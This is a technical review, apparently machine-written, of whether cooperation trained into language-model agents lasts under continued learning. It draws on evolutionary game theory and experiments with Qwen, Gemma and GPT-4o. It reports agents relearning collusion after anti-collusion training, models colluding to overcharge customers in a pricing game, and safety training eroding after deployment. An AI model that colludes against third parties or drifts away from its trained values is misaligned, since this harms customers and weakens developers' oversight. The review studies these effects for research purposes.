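# Whether Trained Cooperation Survives When AI Agents Keep Learning From One Another

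## The question, the games and three meanings of stability

Developers can train an AI agent to cooperate, such as by sharing information honestly with other agents or taking less than it could so that others do better. The agent seldom stays the same after deployment. It may keep learning from its own results or copy what works for others, and a newer version that earned more may replace it. Since the 1970s, biologists and economists have studied the closely related question of when help that leaves the helper worse off can last in a population whose members imitate or out-reproduce one another. Their theory uses small games with exact payoffs, and researchers have begun to run comparable experiments on language models.

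In this report, a *cooperative disposition* is a lasting tendency to accept a loss for another's benefit, whether it comes from training, reward design or written instructions. *Continued learning* is any later change driven by success among other agents.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of the problem in *Alignment Tipping Process*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, not to collude, once with DPO, which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and once with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Eight copies then played three rounds of a game in which each chose whether to collude. If at least four did, every colluder's capital grew by a fifth. If fewer did, the colluders lost a fifth. Abstainers' capital stayed the same either way. The untrained model colluded in 76.8% of its choices; DPO cut that to 57.1% and GRPO to 35.7%.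 The samples were probably small, since all three percentages are whole fractions of 56, which is eight agents in seven versions of the game. After each round the agents saw everyone's choices and the results, and the rates rose again. When collusion needed six or eight agents to succeed, early failures discouraged them, and collusion often fell to near zero by the last round.

So the effect of the same training faded under one set of payoffs and lasted under another. The weights never changed during play, so all later learning came from the record of past rounds in the prompt. The game was also a coordination game, in which colluding gives a higher payoff only if enough others join, while most of the theory below concerns a harsher game in which defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the others do.

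### Where a disposition sits and what can act on it

A developer can train a disposition into a model's weights. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, at OpenAI, ran reinforcement learning on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and fairness, and asked whether the traits persist beyond the training distribution. A developer can instead write the disposition into the reward function, so that an agent counts part of another's gain as its own. García and Traulsen (2025) object in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that if every agent in a system has the same built-in reward, some central authority must be enforcing it, and that authority could just as well order the agents to cooperate. A developer can also put the disposition in written instructions, which takes the least effort and is the easiest to change.

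Later pressure on a cooperative disposition takes at least four forms. Gradient updates gradually shift the weights towards whatever earned reward. Imitation copies a behaviour from an agent that did better. Replacement swaps a whole agent, including its weights and instructions, for a copy of a better earner. Someone, or the agent itself, may also revise the instructions. The effect of each pressure depends on the kind of disposition it acts on. A cooperative term in the reward function keeps working through any number of gradient updates, as long as the updates use that reward. A disposition that exists only in the weights has no such support once an operator starts training on profit.

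Han and colleagues also tested an agent that learned only from its own rewards, with no peers to copy. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then gave it easy problems on which the tool was not worth using. After five of these, the GRPO-trained model used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%. The model without that training fell only to 24.8%, so the trained model ended up using the tool less often. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) hypothesizes that such drift occurs because safety training comes late in a model's development and stays shallow, so later experience easily erodes it.

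### The donation game and its strategies

In the donation game, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, where b is greater than c. A player earns b − c when both cooperate, −c when only it does, b when only the partner does, and 0 when neither does. Every worked example below uses b = 2 and c = 1. With these values, a player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. Two self-interested players therefore defect and earn 0, although each would earn 1 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium when the game is played once, meaning the only combination of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

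Repetition changes this only if the players do not know when the game will end. If they know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Theorists therefore let the game continue after each round with probability δ, which makes the expected number of rounds 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ = 0.9.

Many strategies for the repeated game are reactive, meaning they depend only on the partner's last move. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, describe a reactive strategy by two numbers: p, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference r = p − q is the degree of reciprocity.

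| Strategy | First move | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always defect (ALLD) | defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | cooperate | 1 | between 0 and 1 | 1 − q |

ALLC and ALLD both have zero reciprocity because neither responds to the partner's moves. Win-stay lose-shift does not fit in the table because it also depends on the player's own last move. It starts by cooperating, repeats its move after scoring 2 or 1, and switches after scoring 0 or −1.

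Expected totals over a whole game, for the strategy in the row against the strategy in the column, come to:

| | against ALLC | against TFT | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| TFT | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| ALLD | 20 | 2 | 0 |

ALLD exploits ALLC in all ten expected rounds. Against TFT it gains 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. It gains more against GTFT, which cooperates in the first round and then with probability q in each of the other nine expected rounds. At q = 1/3, GTFT cooperates in four rounds on average, so it loses 4 and ALLD gains 8. Win-stay lose-shift alternates against ALLD, cooperating in every odd-numbered round. The expected number of those rounds is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so it loses 5.26 and ALLD gains 10.53. When no one defects or makes mistakes, the cooperative strategies all earn 10 with each other, and an observer could not tell them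 apart.

### How strategies spread

Models of this kind run on two time scales, as *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* describes. Players with fixed strategies meet and play repeated games on the short time scale, and strategies become more or less common on the long one according to their payoffs.

The standard description of the long time scale is the replicator equation,

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(\pi_i - \bar{\pi}),$$

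where $x_i$ is the share of the population using strategy i, $\pi_i$ is what that strategy earns against the current population, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the population average. A strategy grows when it earns more than average. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, note that the same equation follows from two different stories. In one, individuals reproduce at a rate proportional to their payoff. In the other, nobody reproduces, and individuals copy better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain.

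Suppose a population contains only TFT and ALLD, with TFT at share x. TFT earns 10x − (1 − x), or 11x − 1, and ALLD earns 2x. These payoffs are equal at x = 1/9. TFT takes over if it starts above that share, and ALLD takes over if TFT starts below it. With only ALLC and ALLD, ALLD earns more at every mixture and always takes over. With only ALLC and TFT, everyone earns 10, so the shares don't change.

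That last case exposes a weakness of the equation, which ignores chance because it assumes an infinitely large population. Real populations of agents are finite, and the usual model for them is the Moran process. At each step, one agent produces a copy of itself, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. Fitness is some increasing function of the payoff $\pi$, commonly $e^{w\pi}$, where $w$, the intensity of selection, sets how much payoff matters relative to chance, and payoff has no effect when $w = 0$.

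Without further mutation, a single mutant's descendants eventually either die out or take over. The chance that they take over is the *fixation probability*, and Traulsen and Hauert derive it as follows. Let $\phi_j$ be the chance of takeover from j mutants in a population of N, and let $T_j^+$ and $T_j^-$ be the chances that the next step adds or removes a mutant. A single step cannot change the chance of takeover on average, so what the mutants stand to gain from a step up must balance what they stand to lose from a step down:

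$$T_j^+\,(\phi_{j+1}-\phi_j) = T_j^-\,(\phi_j-\phi_{j-1}).$$

Each difference $\phi_{j+1}-\phi_j$ therefore equals the previous difference times $\gamma_j = T_j^-/T_j^+$. All the differences together must sum to 1, because takeover has probability 0 from no mutants and probability 1 from N. Solving for one mutant gives

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \gamma_1 + \gamma_1\gamma_2 + \cdots + \gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_{N-1}}.$$

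In the Moran process, $\gamma_j$ is the residents' fitness divided by the mutants' fitness when there are j mutants. If mutants and residents earn the same, every $\gamma_j$ is 1 and the formula reduces to 1/N, as it should, since N agents with equal fitness are each equally likely to become the ancestor of everyone.

The neutral value, 1/N, is the benchmark. In a population of 100, a neutral mutant has a 1% chance of taking over. A mutant with a constant 10% fitness advantage has only about a 9% chance, because most such mutants die out by bad luck while they are still few. One with a constant 10% disadvantage succeeds about three times in a million. In a population this size, selection almost always stops a mutant that does somewhat worse, but it does nothing to stop one that does equally well.

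### Three questions behind the word "stable"

Researchers call a cooperative population stable in at least three senses, and the same population can pass on one and fail on another.

**Does it repel a rare mutant?** Write u(s, m) for what strategy s earns against strategy m. A resident strategy s is evolutionarily stable if every mutant m either earns less than residents do against residents, u(s, s) > u(m, s), or ties with them there and earns less than they do against mutants, u(s, m) > u(m, m). ALLC is not evolutionarily stable, because ALLD earns 20 against it while residents earn 10. TFT meets the condition against ALLD, since residents earn 10 and ALLD earns 2, but it ties with ALLC on both comparisons, so it is not evolutionarily stable either. It is only neutrally stable, meaning that no rare mutant does better but some do equally well. ALLD is the only evolutionarily stable strategy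 of the three, because it earns 0 against itself while TFT earns −1 against it and ALLC earns −10.

**Does it also withstand drift?** ALLC mutants among TFT players earn the same payoff as everyone else, so their number rises and falls by chance. In a population of N, the descendants of a single mutant take over completely with probability 1/N. Even without a complete takeover, once ALLC has replaced enough TFT players, a defector that would have failed against TFT alone can succeed by exploiting the ALLC players. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion and report that every strategy is vulnerable to it when strategies are unrestricted and the game is repeated enough.

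**How much of the time does it cooperate?** If mutants keep arriving, no population stays in one state forever, so we can measure the share of time it spends cooperating. Consider a population of 20 with only TFT and ALLD, where mutants of both kinds are equally frequent but so rare that each one dies out or takes over before the next appears. Let $\rho_T$ be the chance that one TFT mutant takes over a population of defectors, and $\rho_D$ the chance that one ALLD mutant takes over a population of TFT agents. The population then spends a fraction $\rho_T/(\rho_T+\rho_D)$ of its time at TFT. By the formula above, $\rho_D/\rho_T$ is the product of all the $\gamma_j$. This product is $e^{-60w}$ when fitness is $e^{w\pi}$ and payoffs from the table are averaged over the 19 other agents. The population therefore spends about 65% of its time at TFT when w = 0.01 and about 95% when w = 0.05.

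Selection works against a lone mutant of either strategy in a population of the other, so TFT and ALLD are equally stable here by the rare-mutant test. A TFT mutant has to reach four copies by luck before selection starts to favour it. The population still spends most of its time cooperating, because TFT needs less luck to invade ALLD than ALLD needs to invade TFT.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, found that when ALLC is added, a finite population cycles from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. ALLD is the only strict equilibrium of that game, meaning the only strategy against which every alternative does worse. Even so, the population's average composition over time can be entirely TFT. In a similar simulation by García and Traulsen, with 20 agents and one mutation per thousand copies, the population spent much of its time in mixtures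 of TFT and ALLC where everybody cooperates, until drift allowed defectors to invade. When they allowed every deterministic strategy that responds to the partner's last move, the long-run level of cooperation fell modestly, which suggests that the three-strategy model overstates it. The share of time spent cooperating therefore depends on which mutants the modeller allows.

Which of these questions matters depends on the deployment. An operator who runs a fleet of agents for a month, with few changes, mostly needs to know whether a stray defector can spread among them. For a system that will keep copying and revising its agents for years, the share of time they spend cooperating is probably the more useful measure.

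### What the analogy assumes

Applying this theory to AI agents means treating reward as reproductive success and training updates as mutation and selection. This is close to literal when an operator selects agents by their earnings, retiring low earners and launching copies of high earners. The analogy is less obvious for an agent that learns without being copied. In that case, the "population" is inside the agent, and a strategy's share of the population becomes the probability that the agent's policy gives to an action.

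This reading has been proved for some simple learning rules. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out Börgers and Sarin's result for Cross learning, a rule that raises the probability of the action the agent just took in proportion to the payoff. As the steps shrink, the learning follows the replicator equation. For a version of Q-learning, another standard method, exploration adds a second term that acts like mutation, pushing the policy towards giving every action equal probability. But the Cross-learning theorem holds only over a fixed, finite stretch of time, so it does not by itself support conclusions about long-run shares. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) surveys extensions to other algorithms and stresses a difficulty they all share, which is that each agent must adapt to others that are also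 changing as they learn.

The replicator equation is a looser match for language models, which learn by policy gradients. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) and *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) both show that ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax policy, which turns scores into probabilities, does not quite follow the replicator equation, although a modified method called natural gradient does. The gap is largest for rare behaviour. With two actions and a fixed payoff difference Δ, the replicator equation moves the probability x of the better action at rate x(1 − x)Δ, while the ordinary gradient moves it at 2x²(1 − x)²Δ, which is about fifty times slower at x = 0.01. So when defecting has the higher payoff, a model that almost never defects may take much longer to learn this than the replicator equation predicts, and in a short experiment the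 delay could look like stability. The match is closer for where learning ends up. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) credits Bernasconi and colleagues with a proof that, in symmetric games, softmax policy gradient also converges to evolutionarily stable strategies when it starts near them.

Mutation is the weaker part of the analogy. In the simplest models, a mutant is a strategy drawn at random. New variants of a language model depend on what the model already tends to do and on what people choose to train or write into it, and nobody has a good account of how those variants are distributed. The distribution may matter a great deal, since García and van Veelen argue that the way mutation explores the possible strategies affects the level of cooperation more than the players' sophistication does.

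García and Traulsen expect mechanisms that align individual and group incentives to work however the agents learn. Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations give some reason to doubt this. Their selfish gradient learners with equal learning rates all settle on ALLD (always defect), whereas earlier studies of imitating populations with mutation found endless cycles in the same space of strategies.

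## How cooperation is trained into language models, and what kind of cooperation results

Later learning acts on the disposition that the original training produced, and two models that both cooperate with copies of themselves may have very different dispositions. Developers have three main ways to train cooperation into a language model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, they write or collect example answers and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to give such answers. In preference optimisation, they use comparisons between answers to train the model, either directly, as in DPO, or through a second model that learns to predict the preferences and scores each answer, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the third method, the model plays a game and receives a reward the developer defines, which can include the partner's payoff or a penalty for breaking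 a norm.

Any of these training methods can produce a model that cooperates with a cooperative partner. What the model does after a defection depends on whether the examples, comparisons or rewards covered that case.

### Rewards with a moral term

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) wrote rewards of this kind for Gemma2-2b-it, a small open-weight model from Google. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner got 0. These payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point for each player. Each prompt showed only the previous round's moves, so the model could learn to react to its partner's last move but not to earlier ones. The actions had neutral names, "action1" and "action2", to keep the model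 from recalling textbook answers.

The selfish reward was the model's own points, and the Utilitarian reward was both players' points added together. The Deontological reward was a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. A fourth reward combined the model's own points with that penalty. These definitions determine how much more reward the model gets in a round by cooperating than by defecting:

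| Reward | after the partner cooperated | after the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −1 | −1 |
| Utilitarian | +2 | +2 |
| Deontological | +3 | 0 |
| Selfish plus Deontological | +2 | −1 |

The Utilitarian reward favours cooperation whatever the partner does. The combined reward favours tit-for-tat, at least if the model maximises its reward one round at a time. The Deontological reward does not depend on what the model does after its partner defects.

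Training ran for 1,000 updates, mostly against a tit-for-tat partner, and the results largely fit the table. With the selfish reward, the model learned to defect, even though steady cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 3 points a round and steady defection earns only 1 after the first round. This is probably because the training credited each move only with the points from its own round. The Utilitarian model learned to cooperate, and the Deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator. When two models learned at the same time, the selfish and Deontological rewards produced similar results, but the Utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection.

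The two moral rewards produced clearly different behavior when Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models against a partner that moved at random. The Utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, whatever the partner had just done. It did so even in a game where mutual "defection" gives each player 4 and mutual "cooperation" gives each 1, so cooperating worked against the goal of its own reward. The Deontological model mostly defected after its partner defected and almost never after its partner cooperated. In the previous section's terms, the Utilitarian model is close to ALLC and the Deontological model is closer to tit-for-tat.

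It is doubtful how much of this behavior reflects a moral disposition. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model appeared moral and the moral models appeared selfish, because each kept choosing the word it had learned to choose. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. In an everyday version of the dilemma, about cleaning a shared flat, the trained models' choices were closer to random, though they still leaned in the direction of their training. A model of two billion parameters that answers without reasoning may be especially prone to this, and a larger one might learn something more general.

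Tennant and colleagues also tested whether moral training can undo selfish training. They trained a model on the selfish reward for 500 updates and then on a moral reward for another 500. Cooperation rose but did not reach the level of models that had only moral training, although the two kinds of model played similarly in later tests. A cooperative agent that keeps learning may face the reverse order, moral training followed by training on its own points, which the experiment did not include. The results give no reason to expect the effects of moral training to last longer, since a few hundred updates considerably weakened those of selfish training. Experiments that put cooperative models through reinforcement learning against other learners come closer to testing whether cooperation survives.

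### Demonstrations computed from a utility function

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used demonstrations instead. They took two types of agent from economics, computed what each would do in a range of games, and fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the answers. *Homo economicus* maximises its own expected payoff. *Homo moralis*, which comes from the theory of how preferences evolve, also gives weight to what it would earn if everyone acted as it does:

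$$U = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,\hat{y}) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x).$$

Here x is the agent's strategy, $\hat{y}$ is the strategy it expects from its partner, and π is its own expected payoff. The weight κ was 0.5 for the moral agent. Each type of agent had 400 training examples, all from a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice before moving. Each example included step-by-step reasoning for the answer.

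This version of the game is useful because it separates cooperation after cooperation from cooperation after defection. Averaged over six sets of payoffs, the cooperation rates were:

| | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| *Homo economicus* | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| *Homo moralis* | 98% | 89% | 6% |

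GPT-4o was therefore already strongly reciprocal before anyone fine-tuned it for these games. Fine-tuning for self-interest removed the reciprocity completely, but the model still cooperated when it moved first, even though defecting was the better choice given its stated beliefs about its partner. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened because many of their training examples had payoffs that made cooperating the best first move.

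Moral fine-tuning changed the averages little but made the model more responsive to payoffs. In one of the six versions, the two players earned 90 points in total if both cooperated and 100 if one exploited the other. An agent that asks what would happen if everyone followed its rule has less reason to insist on mutual cooperation there. The moral model's rate of cooperation after cooperation was 32% in that version and 100% in the other five. GPT-4o itself cooperated at least 90% of the time in all six.

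Instructions alone changed GPT-4o's behavior much less. It kept cooperating at high rates whether the researchers told it to be self-interested or to balance self-interest with morality. Models also differ a great deal in how much they cooperate to begin with. o3-mini and o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason about mathematics and code, almost never cooperated in the same prisoner's dilemmas.

The same tendency to cooperate can help or harm people outside the game. In one experiment, two agents repeatedly set prices as competing sellers, so cooperating with each other meant overcharging customers. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, unmodified GPT-4o set the highest prices, close to a monopolist's, and the moral agent set the lowest, though still above the competitive level. When the prompt stressed competition, the moral agent priced below that level. Moral training therefore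 reduced the harmful kind of cooperation in this experiment.

### Training stages and the memory curse

Both of those projects trained models specifically for games, but most deployed models have only general post-training. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how that affects cooperation. It took seven families of open-weight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and compared three released versions of each, for a total of 21 models. The base version has only learned to predict text, the second has also had supervised fine-tuning, and the third has then had preference optimisation or reinforcement learning on a reward.

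Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds in seven games, which included a public goods game, a three-player donation game and a volunteer's dilemma, where one player must bear a cost for all. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and did not mention the actual stopping point. In one condition the model could see the last two rounds, and in the other the last forty. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers had named the drop in cooperation with a longer visible record the *memory curse*. Liu and colleagues asked at which stage of training it appears. For the six games with two choices, the average changes were:

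| Version | Change in cooperation from 2 to 40 visible rounds | Families in which cooperation fell |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| After preference or reward optimisation | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

Most of the extra decline appears with supervised fine-tuning. The estimate is rough because it rests on only seven model families, which differ widely. The 95% interval for the additional drop from base to fine-tuned models is about 0.2 to 13.7 points. The further drop from the fine-tuned version to the third version could be zero. In one family, InternLM2, the base model had a bigger memory curse than its trained versions.

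The trained models also cooperated less. With forty visible rounds, base models cooperated in about 54% of donation-game choices, compared with 13 to 16% after supervised fine-tuning and 9 to 12% after the last stage. In the games where all players had the same two choices, trained models reduced their cooperation more than base models did as cooperating required a larger sacrifice or produced less benefit.

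Some base models barely respond to the game at all, so their results don't show that base models have a more robust cooperative disposition which training then damages. The base version of SmolLM2 joined the shared project in the assurance game, a coordination game, about 99% of the time whatever the payoff for success. In the traveler's dilemma, where high claims are the cooperative choice, it claimed close to the minimum at every setting. Its cooperation also did not change with the length of the record. A model that almost always picks the same option will show no memory curse, but it may not have a real cooperative disposition either.

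Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages. With forty rounds of history visible, cooperation was 54% in the base model, 46% after supervised fine-tuning and 39% after RLHF. It then rose to 56% after reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers, and stayed between 54% and 58% through later training on mathematics, code and software repair. None of the stages after RLHF aimed at cooperation. This is only one family, but the results suggest that developers should measure cooperation again after further training for other purposes. Longer history still reduced cooperation more, on average, at every later stage than in the base model, although after the code training the difference was only about a point and well within the variation between runs.

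### Why playing against a copy exaggerates a change

In self-play, a model's partners are copies of itself, so replacing it with a later version replaces them too. If the new version is a little quicker to stop cooperating, its partners are as well, and each copy reacts to its partners' worse record of cooperation.

The reactive strategies of the previous section show how large this effect can be. Suppose two identical agents each cooperate with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. In the long run, their cooperation rate x must satisfy x = px + q(1 − x), which gives

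$$x = \frac{q}{1-r}, \qquad r = p-q.$$

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.30, two copies of the agent cooperate about 86% of the time. If training lowers q to 0.10 and leaves p unchanged, the new agent cooperates 83% of the time with a partner that still cooperates at random 86% of the time, but only 67% of the time with a copy of itself. The drop is therefore 3 percentage points with the fixed partner and 19 in self-play. The multiplier is 1/(1 − r), where r = p − q after training, so it is largest for the most reciprocal agents. Liu and colleagues propose this kind of feedback as a possible explanation of the memory curse, but they did not test it directly.

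They did run tests that hold the past fixed, in which different models see the same record and make a single choice, so any difference comes from the models and not from their partners. In one such test, they told the models in the prompt either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. An agent that cooperates only to protect future gains should stop cooperating in the last round. Averaged over all models and records, cooperation in the donation game was 61% in the last round and 64% otherwise. In the public goods game, it was half a percentage point higher in the last round. Only the common-pool game, where players restrain their use of a shared resource, showed a large effect in the expected direction, with 44% cooperation in the last round and 59% otherwise.

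In a second test, models played a public goods game with the records either shown or hidden. When the game was set to continue, showing the records lowered contributions by 16 points in fine-tuned models and by 22 in those trained with preference or reward optimisation. In a final round, the drops were 16 and 12 points. In the last round, past behaviour cannot affect what a player gains by withholding its contribution, so these models seem to be reacting to the past at least as much as planning for the future. Hiding the records also shortened the prompt, which may account for some of the effect. The test left out the base models, so the claim that post-training strengthens the memory curse still rests on self-play.

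### Higher stakes and bigger numbers

An experiment with commercial models at first seems to show the opposite. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves in five languages, with all payoffs scaled by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This scaling leaves the incentives unchanged, so a player who cares only about payoffs should behave the same way at every scale. But cooperation, pooled across the models, rose as the payoffs grew.

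The researchers compared this with a simulated population of 100 agents that copy better earners, where larger payoffs have the same effect as stronger selection. With ten rounds and occasional mistakes, stronger selection favoured always defecting (ALLD). At payoff multipliers of 0.25 and above, ALLD made up between 45% and 100% of the simulated population, while only 26% to 31% of the language models' games resembled it.

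Two models account for most of the pooled trend. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, and GPT-5.4 Nano's ranged from 44% to 68%. Qwen3 became slightly less cooperative as payoffs grew, while Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation fell and then recovered. Without Grok, the effect common to all the models is no longer statistically significant, although a weaker pooled association remains. Most of the change happened at multipliers of 1 or less, where payoffs include small decimals, so the models may be reacting to how the numbers are written.

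The two studies are compatible. Liu and colleagues changed the cost of cooperating relative to its benefits, and their trained models cooperated less when it became less worthwhile. The payoff-scaling experiment kept that ratio fixed, and it also used different models in a shorter game with a known end. The evolutionary baseline is compatible with the language models' behaviour too, because it describes which strategies spread when agents copy successful ones, and these models never copied anyone. If someone selected among the models by earnings, the baseline might predict the result fairly well.

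Han, Huynh and colleagues separated each model's tendency to repeat its own last move from its tendency to match its partner's, and found that the tendency to repeat was stronger in all five models. This result is less prominent but may matter more for the kind of cooperation involved. Four models also tended to match their partner, but Qwen3 cooperated slightly less after its partner cooperated. Written instructions were also unreliable. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". Qwen3 and Grok did so at every payoff scale.

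### Cooperation borrowed from the company

Models can also pick up cooperation from the agents around them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested whether this cooperation lasts. Groups of ten played a public goods game for ten rounds. Zero, one or two members of each group were simple programs that always contributed everything, and the others ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Without the programs, the models first contributed about 55% of their wealth, and this share fell by about three percentage points a round. One program nearly stopped the decline, and two made contributions rise.

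In round 11, each agent played once with nine strangers, keeping only a summary of its own beliefs and no record of earlier contributions. Agents that had spent ten rounds with generous companions did not give significantly more than the others. The one exception was GPT-4.1, which contributed about two tokens more than otherwise expected if it had played with two generous programs and everyone's contributions had been public. That could easily be chance, since there were three runs per condition and many combinations to compare. The underlying model mattered much more than past companions. DeepSeek contributed about 4 of its 10 tokens, Gemini more, and GPT-4.1 very little.

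Hu and colleagues interpret the result as compliance without internalised norms, but much of it has a simpler explanation. The companions had changed only the text in the models' context, and the test removed nearly all of that text. The test also replaced a repeated game with a single round, in which even a committed reciprocator has no past cooperation to return or future cooperation to protect. The result shows that cooperation in a group may depend on the group's current record and disappear when that record is removed, but it does not show that cooperation trained into weights would also disappear.

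Moral language in the prompt is not a reliable substitute for training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that models in repeated dilemmas often failed to act morally even when the prompt made the moral context explicit, especially when acting morally lowered their own payoffs.

### Unconditional, reciprocal or dependent on context

These experiments found three kinds of cooperation. An *unconditional* cooperator, such as the Utilitarian Gemma model, keeps cooperating after a defection. A *reciprocal* cooperator, such as GPT-4o in the sequential dilemma, cooperates after cooperation and rarely after defection. For a *context-dependent* cooperator, the probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection both change with the prompt, the length of the record, the other players or even the units of the payoffs.

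The difference is large once a defector appears. In single games, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time on the first move and 2% of the time after a defection. If it kept those rates in the ten-round donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, it would cooperate with a permanent defector about 1.15 times and give it 2.3 points. An unconditional cooperator would give it 20. The total for a context-dependent agent can't be calculated until the context is specified, and a defector that can influence the record or the prompt may be able to choose one that favours it.

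A developer cannot distinguish the first two kinds of cooperation through self-play if no agent ever defects. The developer has to insert defections, measure the two probabilities separately, and repeat the measurement with longer records and different payoffs.

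## Direct invasion: which cooperative strategies a defector can enter

An agent's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection also determine whether a defector can spread among copies of that agent. We can check this with the rare-mutant test from the first section.

### The test and the cost of getting started

Let mutants m make up a small share η of a population of residents s, with every agent equally likely to meet any other. The average payoffs are

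$$\text{resident: } (1-\eta)\,u(s,s)+\eta\,u(s,m), \qquad \text{mutant: } (1-\eta)\,u(m,s)+\eta\,u(m,m).$$

Nearly all meetings are with residents, so the outcome depends on u(s, s) and u(m, s) if they differ. If they are equal, it depends on the rare meetings with mutants. This is why the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy has two parts. García and van Veelen credit the concept to Maynard Smith and Price.

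André (2023), in *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem*, points out that the tie-break never matters in most games that biologists study. Repeated games are the main exception. Ties are common in them because two strategies that would respond differently to a defection behave identically as long as nobody defects. André adds that the tie-break is a weak force, since mutants seldom meet each other while they are rare.

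With the standard numbers (b = 2, c = 1 and ten expected rounds), ALLD can enter a population of ALLC but not one of TFT, as the first section showed. TFT in turn has trouble entering a population of defectors, where it needs enough other TFT agents to make up for what it loses in each first round. If the game lasts n rounds on average and TFT has share x, TFT earns xn(b − c) − (1 − x)c and ALLD earns xb. Setting these equal gives

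$$x^* = \frac{c}{(n-1)(b-c)},$$

which again gives 1/9 for the standard numbers. The threshold reaches 1 when δ = c/b, and in games shorter than that TFT cannot hold out against ALLD at any share.

A more forgiving strategy needs a much larger initial share of the population. GTFT with q = 1/3 loses 4 to each defector, who gains 8 from it, so the two strategies earn the same when GTFT's share x satisfies 10x − 4(1 − x) = 8x, or x = 2/3. Both GTFT and TFT repel a single defector, but GTFT can recover only while defectors make up less than one third of the population, compared with eight-ninths for TFT.

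ALLD is evolutionarily stable only if few mutant strategies are possible. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) notes that in a population of defectors, this strategy earns the same payoff of 0 as everyone else. If agents may use any strategy and never make mistakes, no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable.

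### How much a reciprocator can forgive

Suppose an agent faces a reactive partner. Cooperating now costs the agent c. It also raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round from q to p, an increase of r, which is worth br if there is a next round. The net value of one more act of cooperation is therefore

$$\delta b r - c.$$

This value is the same in every round, regardless of history, so an agent's total payoff against a reactive partner is a constant plus this value times the expected number of times the agent cooperates. No strategy does better than ALLC if the value is positive, or better than ALLD if it is negative.

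This greatly simplifies the test, because a resident that no unconditional mutant can beat is also safe from every more elaborate one. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) proves the corresponding result for infinitely repeated games with any finite number of actions. The game must be additive, meaning that each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the other player does. The donation game is additive, but many other prisoner's dilemmas are not.

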